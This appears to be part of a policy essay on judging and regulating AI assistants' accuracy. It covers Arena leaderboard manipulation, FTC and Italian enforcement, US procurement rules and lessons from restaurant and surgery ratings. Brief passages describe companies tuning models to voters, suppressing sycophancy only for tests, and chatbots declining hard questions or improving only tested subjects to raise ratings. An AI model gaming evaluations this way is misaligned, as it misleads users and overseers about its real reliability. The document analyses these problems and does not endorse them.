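The simulation by Singh and colleagues doesn't settle how much testing several versions raises a score. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena also objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

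New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck. But if a company picks a version because voters like its style, that version keeps its advantage. Arena considers this good because it helps companies find their best models. Whether those models are also the most accurate depends on what voters notice.

Companies also receive the questions people ask their models on Arena, and can use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of Arena's. The added data helped little with other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI system judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human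 voters. But the experiment shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

Llama 4 also showed that a ranked model may not be the one people can use. Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released for download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

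Arena has since changed its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), still lets companies test several versions privately. If people voted on a model before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested. These rules reduce how much companies gain from a lucky score and the risk of another mix-up like the one with Llama 4, but companies can still tune their released models to suit voters' tastes.

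### How far manipulation could move a model

The order at the top can depend on a few votes even when nobody cheats. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing two of 57,477 votes. The two models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so a reader should have treated them as tied anyway. The result doesn't mean that two votes could lift a weak model to the top.

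Deliberate manipulation could do more. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, took a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and calculated how the ranking would have changed if someone had interfered. They considered three kinds of interference:

| What someone manipulates | Largest gain for one model |
|---|---|
| Votes, including votes on other models | 20 places |
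| Questions, chosen to suit one model | 15 places |
| The list of models, by adding extra ones | 15 places |
| Questions and the list of models together | 45 places |

These are the largest gains. Adding models usually moved the favoured model up one to seven places, and even the combined method moved only nine models up more than ten places. The bigger gains from votes or questions could require up to 10,000 extra votes, a tenth of the whole set.

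Fleisig and colleagues trace the weakness to a similarity between the Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count, an election method in which candidates earn points for every rival a voter ranks below them. A candidate's total then depends on who else is running, so adding a candidate can change the order of two others. Kiribati uses the method in some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations there.

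People can raise a model's ranking by choosing questions that suit it, which is especially hard to police because every vote can be sincere. Even when nobody does this, if models differ in how well they handle law, programming or Hungarian, the overall order depends on how often voters ask about each.

Leaderboard operators could make manipulation harder by requiring voters to log in, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and limiting how many similar models a company can enter. They could also give each language or subject a fixed weight, so that a flood of one kind of question wouldn't change the overall result. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a version of the ranking formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest gain from adding models, from 15 places to eight, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

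They didn't try any of this on a live site. In their data, moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a similar change there might take up to 100,000. Its leaderboards for code and search have far fewer votes, so they are easier to manipulate.

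### When voters become harder to please

Users often complain that an assistant has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed it, but the users' standards may also have risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated these explanations by studying 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only comparisons between models whose versions stayed fixed, so changes in the models could hardly explain a trend.

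For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time. People who started voting in 2024 were also harsher in their first vote than those who started in 2023, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

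Harder questions could have the same effect, but the rise remained after Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. It also remained when they allowed for changes to the website. They had no access to the questions themselves, so they could have missed subtler changes in them.

Voters rejected both answers more often, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. There is therefore little sign that voters had become better at telling good answers from bad ones.

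Anyone who compares approval ratings from different dates needs to allow for this. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured for 2024, the share of people rejecting both answers from an unchanged pair of models would rise from 17% to about 28% in six months. A company could easily mistake that rise for a fault in its model.

Votes can also hide progress if users' standards rise. Chen and colleagues calculated that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 in 78% of battles. Yet voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time at the end of that period, about the same as the 19.4% at the start.

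One way to correct for voters becoming harsher over time is to keep a few unchanged models on the site and measure how much more harshly people judge them. Chen and colleagues tested this by estimating the trend from some models and subtracting it from the results of others. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Direct choices between two answers need less correction, because a voter judges both at the same time and by the same standard.

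### What votes measure well

Votes are good evidence of which answers people prefer, and different groups of voters agree fairly well. Zilinskas and colleagues compared 49 models that appeared on both Compar:IA and Arena, and found a correlation of 0.79 between the two raw rankings. The correlations with outside tests suggest that voters tend to prefer more capable models, so a large gap in the ranking can help a user rule out weak ones.

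Votes are most useful when the person who asked is also the best judge of the answer. If the potter wants a description of a new bowl for her online shop, she can tell which of two drafts sounds more like her. Other people's votes on writing tasks are a reasonable guide to which assistant to try. Their votes on tax questions are a poor guide to which assistant gets the rules right, because most people who ask about those rules probably can't tell which answer is right either.

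## What can regulators test, require and punish?

Most people who ask an AI tool about tax rules can't tell whether the answer is right, but a public authority can hire specialists to check it. The authority can also demand documents that consumer groups can't get, and punish a company that refuses to change. So far, authorities have seldom used these powers to check ordinary answers. They have mostly examined companies' claims about their products, the warnings they give, and their promises to government buyers.

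### Holding companies to their own claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which also covers AI products. In one case, Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised accuracy of more than 98% on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained only for academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The tool was correct about 53% of the time on AI-written text that wasn't academic.

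The FTC could win such a case by showing either that the claim was false or misleading, or that the company made it without good evidence. The second is easier to show because the FTC doesn't have to establish the true figure.

Disproving a claim this exaggerated also takes little testing. If the tool were right 98% of the time, the chance of three or more mistakes in 20 texts would be less than 1%. A tool that is right 53% of the time would make about nine mistakes on average.

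The Federal Trade Commission voted 3-0 in August 2025 to approve the final order against Workado. The company may not make claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC for four years. The order contains no fine, but Workado could face civil penalties for violating it.

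Such cases can help honest companies as well as customers. When the FTC announced the proposed order, its head of consumer protection argued that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. This is the lemons problem again, because if anyone can advertise 98% accuracy, a company whose tool really is that accurate gains nothing by saying so.

The Texas attorney general used a state consumer law in a similar way against Pieces Technologies, whose AI tools summarise patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that state investigators thought the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying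 anything. It agreed to explain what any such figures mean and how it calculated them.

That explanation matters because very low error rates are hard to prove. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. It would also need to define "severe" clearly, since a narrower definition lowers the rate without improving any summary.

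These powers work only when a company makes a testable claim. If the maker of the potter's assistant advertised 95% accuracy on tax questions, the FTC could ask for its evidence, and a good score on a general knowledge test wouldn't be enough. If the company promised only a "helpful" assistant, the FTC would have much less to check. Policing claims strictly may therefore lead companies to publish fewer figures, unless another rule requires them to publish some.

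### Making companies warn their users

An authority can also object to what a company leaves out. In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for telling users too little about the risk of false answers. DeepSeek's chatbot already had a notice under the text box that read "Generated by AI, for reference only". A similar notice appeared in answers on sensitive subjects. Both were in English, even for people who wrote in Italian.

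The Italian Competition Authority (2025) closed the case in December 2025, after DeepSeek promised to replace these notices. The new notice, in Italian, tells users always to check answers because they may be inaccurate. It stays below the text box, with a link to the full terms of use, and also appears on the registration page. Answers about medicine, law and money carry an extra reminder. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use, creating what the authority described as the site's first country-specific version.

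Italian law let the authority accept binding promises from DeepSeek instead of deciding whether the company had broken the law. If DeepSeek breaks those promises, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and its business can be suspended for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce the number of false answers. It would remove poor data before training, use specialised questions and answers in later training, and give the model access to current, authoritative sources. The authority welcomed this but considered the warnings sufficient on their own. The decision sets no target for the reduction, so it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had broken this promise, whereas one visit to the website is enough to check the warning.

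Regulators in the case also disagreed about who should supervise chatbots. Italy's communications authority, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, argued that the act covers DeepSeek because it works as a search engine. The competition authority tested this by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned pages about a Dalida song with nearly the same words as its title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The competition authority concluded that a chatbot isn't simply a search engine and kept the case.

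By April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) had closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the maker of Nova AI, an app that gives access to several other companies' chatbots. Both companies agreed to give clearer warnings, and Nova AI's maker also agreed to explain that the app only passes on the chatbots' answers. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, notes that the DeepSeek decision doesn't directly bind other companies, though it shows them what the authority expects.

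These warnings may do little, since a similar one didn't change how the medical students responded to ChatGPT's advice. The authority said its measures would let people decide whether, when and how to use DeepSeek. But the measures don't help anyone choose between DeepSeek and Mistral, because both now have much the same warning.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires even less information about accuracy. Since August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The article also covers marking AI-generated material and disclosing deepfakes. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce the chatbot rule, an authority needs to show only that users weren't told. The potter already knows that her assistant is an AI, so the rule doesn't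 help her with the tax question.

### Testing models and buying them

Some governments test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mostly examine dangerous abilities such as hacking. They can also measure effects on users' beliefs, as the British institute's researchers did after the 2024 election. In September 2025, the American centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models it tested. Neither body can fine a company, so their influence depends on whether companies, customers or other parts of government act on the results.

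A government has more power when it is the customer, because it can refuse to buy or pay. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate answers in favour of an ideology, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

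In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents. Every seller must provide rules on acceptable use, a description of the model (often including test scores), guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its filters, and the results of tests for bias and honesty. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

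The memo sets no pass mark, so one agency could accept a model that another rejects on the same evidence, and a seller can't know in advance how many wrong answers are too many. It does require a way to end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a fault. Its rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into contract terms. Department buyers should set a minimum accuracy for each purchase, and a model must pass accuracy and bias tests before anyone uses it. The contractor must check at least once a year that its model still complies. Where feasible, its tests should include ambiguous questions and "prompt pairs", which are matched questions that differ only in, for example, the political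 party they mention.

The contractor must also describe the subjects on which its model is less reliable and warn users about them. This is more useful than a general warning, since describing where a system tends to fail was the more promising approach in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. If the department reports repeated inaccurate or misleading answers, the contractor must make reasonable corrections at its own expense. These terms don't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

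The Department of Defense issued its own guidance in October 2026 (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Individual offices may adapt the terms to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller companies from bidding.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, chose terms that rely more on the government's own tests. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and indicate uncertainty. The terms took full effect on October 19, 2026.

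| Buyer | Main evidence | What happens if a model falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Contractor's documents and tests, renewed every year | Written notice and time to correct the fault, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| Department of Defense | Contractor's documents and reports of bad answers | Contractor has 15 business days to respond to a notice; failure to correct a fault can breach the contract |
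| GSA | Contractor's documents and the government's automated tests | Government may suspend use at any time |

"Reasonable efforts" is a test of the company's conduct, so a contractor can comply even if its model gives some wrong answers. This is sensible, because no company can yet prevent them all, but a federal contract therefore doesn't certify that a model is accurate.

Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that GSA's March draft let the government test models for truthfulness without revealing its methods. In August, the industry group ACT (2026) asked GSA to disclose how it would evaluate models. The one good reason for secrecy is to stop companies from training a model on the test, and an agency could do that by keeping only the current questions secret. It could publish its marking rules, and each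 year's questions once it had replaced them, so that a company could challenge an unfair result.

Ordinary users may benefit if a company corrects a fault for the government and makes the same correction in its public assistant, but these terms don't require it to change the public assistant. The Department of Energy's contractors give their test summaries to the department on request, and the department doesn't have to publish them. The potter therefore can't use them to choose an assistant, even though her taxes help pay for them.

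### Ordering an audit

An audit could cover the public version of an assistant. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits for such outputs, and for outside evaluators to be free to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. Cheng and colleagues also called for audits of sycophancy before release.

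The letter is not an order, so to punish a company that ignored it, an attorney general would have to bring a case under state law and show, for example, that the company had deceived or harmed consumers. An audit could supply evidence, because evaluators can measure how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong. They would have to test the version the public uses, since a company can suppress much of a model's sycophancy for a test just by changing the model's written instructions.

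Illinois went further in July 2026 by passing a law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this before. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

However, the law covers severe risks, not everyday accuracy. It resembles California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant could give every small trader in Illinois the potter's wrong answer without coming near either threshold.

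The audits could still make accuracy audits easier to introduce later. They will give firms experience in inspecting AI companies and settle practical questions such as what an auditor may see. But auditing accuracy would also require someone to decide which answers are right.

### The danger of an official judge of truth

If an authority decides which answers are right, whoever controls the authority can use it to promote their own views, even without banning anything. A company that depends on government contracts may change its model's answers on a few sensitive subjects to avoid trouble, and users will have no way of knowing why.

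The American purchasing rules show how easily a demand for truth can get mixed up with a political programme. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "benchmarks for model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. In the same passage, he says that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and forbids models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. A supporter and an opponent of diversity programmes could both sincerely promise to remove ideology from a model, yet make opposite changes.

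FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which concluded that true political neutrality in AI is "theoretically and practically impossible". Even a plain answer about a tax cut has to mention some effects before others. Every company would break a rule that required true neutrality, so officials could choose which companies to punish.

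GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its final terms, but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but objects that people can interpret "unsolicited ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new version will do much less harm, but still worries that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the demand for accuracy and objectivity broadly.

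An honest authority can also be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. If regulators had then been marking assistants against official health advice, an assistant that correctly warned people about airborne spread in crowded rooms would have lost marks.

In the United States, what an authority can do also depends on which power it uses, because the First Amendment limits government interference with speech. It doesn't protect misleading advertising under *Central Hudson* (1980), so it is unlikely to block orders like the one against Workado. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can usually require a business to give factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. A warning that answers may contain mistakes would probably qualify, but an official label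 calling an assistant biased probably would not.

A law against false answers would be much harder to defend. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lose protection just because they are false. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. But people also have a right to receive information, so a law that controlled the answers could be vulnerable even if the chatbot had no rights.

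The government has more freedom as a customer, since it needn't buy a model it considers unreliable, but that freedom has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make organisations adopt its policy against prostitution as their own in return for AIDS programme funding. By the same reasoning, contract terms that cover only the model an agency uses are probably legally safer than terms that force a company to change what its assistant tells the public.

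### Rules that require less judgement

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden discusses several rules that might reduce this danger. One would forbid AI systems from stating blatant falsehoods. Finnveden thinks such a law could be good if courts applied it reasonably and set the threshold for "blatant" high enough, but very bad if it became a tool for political agendas.

The potter's case is a good candidate for such a rule because the tax authority has published the rule she asked about, and nobody in any party thinks she may claim both the allowance and her costs. A high threshold would also have protected the correct warning about crowded rooms, provided the law treated an official statement as evidence rather than proof.

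The law couldn't sensibly punish every blatant falsehood, though. An assistant that answers 100 million questions a day with 99.9% accuracy still gives 100,000 wrong answers. A workable law would apply to falsehoods that a company fails to correct after someone reports them, or that occur more often than a stated rate. The Department of Energy's terms already take this approach by referring to "repeated or systemic" inaccuracy.

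The main weakness of the blatant-falsehood rule is that it misses omissions and slant, such as an answer that dwells on the merits of the AI maker's own filing software. If the authority lowers the threshold to cover such answers, it has to judge what a fair answer would include, which brings back the original danger.

Another of Finnveden's proposals would forbid AI systems from systematically making directly contradictory statements to different audiences or in different contexts. The authority could gather evidence by posing as different people. Because it would be checking consistency, it wouldn't have to judge opinions or decide which statement was true.

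The word "systematically" means the authority would have to rule out random variation in a model's answers. The rule would also need an exception for people who ask for one side of an argument, such as students preparing for a debate.

The consistency rule is safer than the prompt-pair tests in the federal contracts, because those tests also require someone to judge whether two parties deserve the same treatment on a question. But a company can satisfy the rule by telling everybody the same falsehood.

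Finnveden also suggests a ban on paying other companies to make their AI systems more favourable to the payer. The authority would look for a payment and an agreement, as in a bribery case, and wouldn't need to show that any answer was false. This makes the rule hard to use against unpopular opinions. The ban would be stricter than American advertising rules, which usually allow paid endorsements if the company discloses the payment. It may be justified because a bias built into an assistant can affect thousands of differently worded answers, and attaching a clear disclosure to each one would be hard.

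The ban would not help the potter with the filing software, because the assistant's maker also sells the software and doesn't need to pay anyone. Regulators could address this by requiring an assistant to disclose when it recommends its maker's own products. The ban also would not stop a company from filling the web with flattering pages in the hope that assistants will repeat them. That would be much harder to police, since anyone may praise a product on their own website.

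### Several judges instead of one

When someone has to judge whether a statement is true, the authority could rely on several evaluators. Finnveden wants as many people as possible to have a technically capable institution they trust, and suggests having institutions with different political affiliations. A law could let the authority act against a statement only when enough of the evaluators agree that it is false.

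The number of evaluators that must agree makes a big difference. Suppose three evaluators each catch 80% of false statements and wrongly condemn 5% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a political party then gains control of one evaluator and makes it condemn every statement the party dislikes and approve every statement it likes.

| Rule for acting | False statements caught | True statements condemned | True statements condemned if the party dislikes them | False statements caught if the party likes them |
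|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captured evaluator decides alone | 80% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 0.7% | 10% | 64% |
| All three must agree | 51% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0% |

The first two columns assume that all the evaluators are honest, and the last two assume that the party has taken control. Requiring all three evaluators to agree protects best against censorship, but it lets any one of them shield its friends. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise for a warning or a demand for correction. For a heavy fine, wrongly punishing a true statement may do enough harm to justify requiring all three.

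Real evaluators will do worse than this because their mistakes will be correlated. Evaluators from every party may believe the same outdated health advice or share an interest in protecting a large local employer. A government could also appoint three evaluators with different party labels but the same loyalties. Letting the opposition choose its own evaluator would help, though small parties and people without a party would still have to trust an evaluator chosen by others.

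Such an arrangement may be easier to agree on early. Finnveden points out that people are more willing to support a strong method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm what they believe. Once an evaluator has embarrassed one party, that party has a reason to oppose it, so legislators would do well to settle the membership and voting rules before the first results come in.

The evaluators could also publish their separate verdicts without having the power to punish. Companies could ignore the verdicts, which would avoid many of the free-speech problems. Readers could see where evaluators who usually disagree had reached the same conclusion. If all three found that an assistant regularly gets tax allowances wrong, the potter would have a good reason to try another one, whichever party she votes for.

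## Would published ratings change what people use and what companies build?

A published rating can improve the answers people get only if it measures a quality that matters to them. People also have to see the rating, understand it and be able to switch to a better assistant. The makers of the worse assistants then have to improve their answers, not just their scores.

A rating loses some of its effect at each step between being published and changing which assistant people use. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users see its poor rating, half of those realise that it concerns questions like theirs, and a fifth of those switch. The assistant then loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% of its users. That loss could still be enough to make the company improve the assistant, which would benefit all its users. Public ratings of AI are only a few years old, so the best evidence on whether companies respond this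 way comes from older markets.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but customers hadn't seen the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the effects of the hygiene grade cards using inspection results, hospital admissions and the sales-tax records of 13,544 restaurants. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A brought in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, which suggested that the higher scores reflected cleaner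 kitchens and not just more lenient inspectors.

The fall in illness made restaurant grading the standard example of a rating that works, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted it. But in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and concluded that this result doesn't hold up. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grade cards arrived, and illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to southern counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

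In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of the state, but accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two findings. So there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades and that scores rose, but not that the food became safer. Anyone who rates chatbots will face the same difficulty, because a rising score could mean better answers or just better preparation for the test.

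The restaurant cards also had advantages that a chatbot rating would lack. Customers saw the card while they were deciding where to eat, and there was often another restaurant nearby. The potter would have to look for a rating on a consumer group's website before she asked her question. Jin and Leslie cite a study of a free service that told parents about the quality and prices of local childcare providers. The study found that care was no better where the service existed.

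Restaurant hygiene is also easier to sum up in one letter than the accuracy of an assistant that is good at programming and bad at tax. And people may stop paying attention to a grade that keeps changing by chance. Ho and colleagues cite research in which school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades were so erratic. Perplexity's fall from first to joint last in the tests by Which? could similarly lead readers to pay less attention to the ratings.

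A rating would reach more people if it appeared inside the assistant or in the app store. The best-rated companies might display theirs voluntarily. Economists have argued that customers will then suspect the companies that show nothing, which can lead the next best to display their ratings too, and so on down to the worst. This argument works only if customers notice that a rating is missing. In the parts of Los Angeles County where restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grade cards, hygiene scores improved almost as much as where display was compulsory, but the owners may have expected display to become compulsory for them soon.

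### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Heart surgery shows how a rating can make things worse. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass operations, and it added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Statisticians adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that aren't in the statisticians' data.

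A surgeon who loses 2% of her healthier patients and 10% of her sicker ones has a death rate of 6% if she operates on equal numbers of each. If she turns away sicker patients until four in five of those she operates on are healthier, her death rate falls to 3.6%, although no operation has become safer. Adjusting for how sick her patients were corrects for this only as far as the records show their illness.

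In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They studied all those admitted with a heart attack, nearly 1.8 million people, and those who had bypass surgery. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on can change who is in the bypass group, but not who is in the heart attack group.

After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 4 to 5% less ill relative to the trend elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Surgeons did more bypass operations, but only on healthier patients. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital costs also rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards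 did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies of New York found large improvements, but they counted only patients who got the operation.

If a rating counts only mistakes in the answers a chatbot gives, its maker could do something similar by having it decline hard questions. This is easier to prevent than in surgery, because testers can put the same questions to every chatbot and count the refusals. It is harder to stop a company from improving its chatbot's answers only on the subjects the test covers. If a rating covers income tax but not welfare benefits, the company may pay specialists to correct the tax answers and leave the benefits answers as they were. Testers can limit this by covering many subjects and writing new questions for every round.

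The report cards did have one good effect. Sicker heart-attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which were probably better able to help them. Ratings could similarly help people choose an assistant for each kind of question. This would be easier than choosing a hospital, since the potter can ask one assistant about her tax return and another about the description of a bowl on the same evening.

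### Do people change assistants?

Many people already use more than one AI assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

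For programming, however, Claude had a 33% share, close to ChatGPT's 39%. This may be because people respond to quality when they can see it, as they often can with code. Word of mouth among programmers could also explain Claude's share.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82% of the 170 users who gave complete answers had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Most of the people surveyed came from online technology forums, so they are not typical. Respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant, including answer quality, speed, value for money and recommendations. Independent test results weren't on the list, so the survey can't show how many people consult them.

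Several things keep people using the same assistant. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant stayed with Gemini for his hobby because it already had information about his love of birds, and telling another model about himself would have taken too much effort. Other participants rewrote their instructions when they got poor answers. That often works, but someone who blames herself for a bad answer has no reason to look for a better assistant.

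Habit may matter too. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had switched from a competitor. The first group may be loyal to the tool they learned first, or the second group may be comparing ChatGPT with something better.

People also use whatever is already on their phones. In PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, 40% of people who had used a built-in assistant for at least one task had used ChatGPT, 40% Gemini and 37% Google Assistant. PYMNTS attributes Google Assistant's share to years of default placement on Android phones. A survey can't separate placement from preference, but few people are likely to have gone looking for Google Assistant, an older product that Google is preparing to retire.

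Even so, ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026 and reached 46.4% by the end of May, according to figures from the research company Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. This makes trust lock-in look less likely for now, but the figures don't show whether people moved for better answers, a lower price or convenience.

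There is some evidence that people will pay for a quality they can't check. Zou had people choose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price, whether the answers contained sponsored content, and what the company did with their conversations. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reviewing those conversations. Users can't tell from an assistant's answers whether anyone reads what they type, just as they can't tell whether its answer to a hard legal question is accurate. But people often say they would pay for things they wouldn't buy, and Zou didn't include accuracy in the choices.

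In the same survey, people who knew a company's policy on training with their data were more likely to protect that data, while being worried about privacy made much less difference. That is encouraging for ratings, because they also inform people. However, people who look up a privacy policy are probably already more inclined to act.

Ratings might most help a good assistant that few people have tried. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou takes this to mean that people come to trust Claude by using it, but it could equally be that people who already trusted it were more likely to start. People also can't judge some kinds of accuracy well from experience. They could learn about those from a trustworthy rating before trying an assistant.

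### What companies publish, and what a buyer could use

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports that accompany new models and describe how the company tested them and what risks it found. Some companies also publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how they want their models to act, for example when a user asks for an opinion on politics. Researchers and journalists can use these documents to catch a company breaking its own rules.

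Specifications and system cards are little help to the potter. A specification describes what the company is aiming for, not how often the assistant achieves it. A system card reports test results, but the company chooses the tests, and a rival may have chosen different ones. Neither document is likely to include how often the assistant gets the rules for small traders right.

Even specialists learn less about AI models than they would like. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, from the training data to the effects of their models on society. The average score was 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to the public, perhaps because business customers insist on it.

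The index also provides rare evidence of how AI companies respond to a rating over several years. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), each company disclosed new information on about 16 of the 100 items, on average, during the second round. So companies responded, at least when someone asked them directly and disclosure took little effort.

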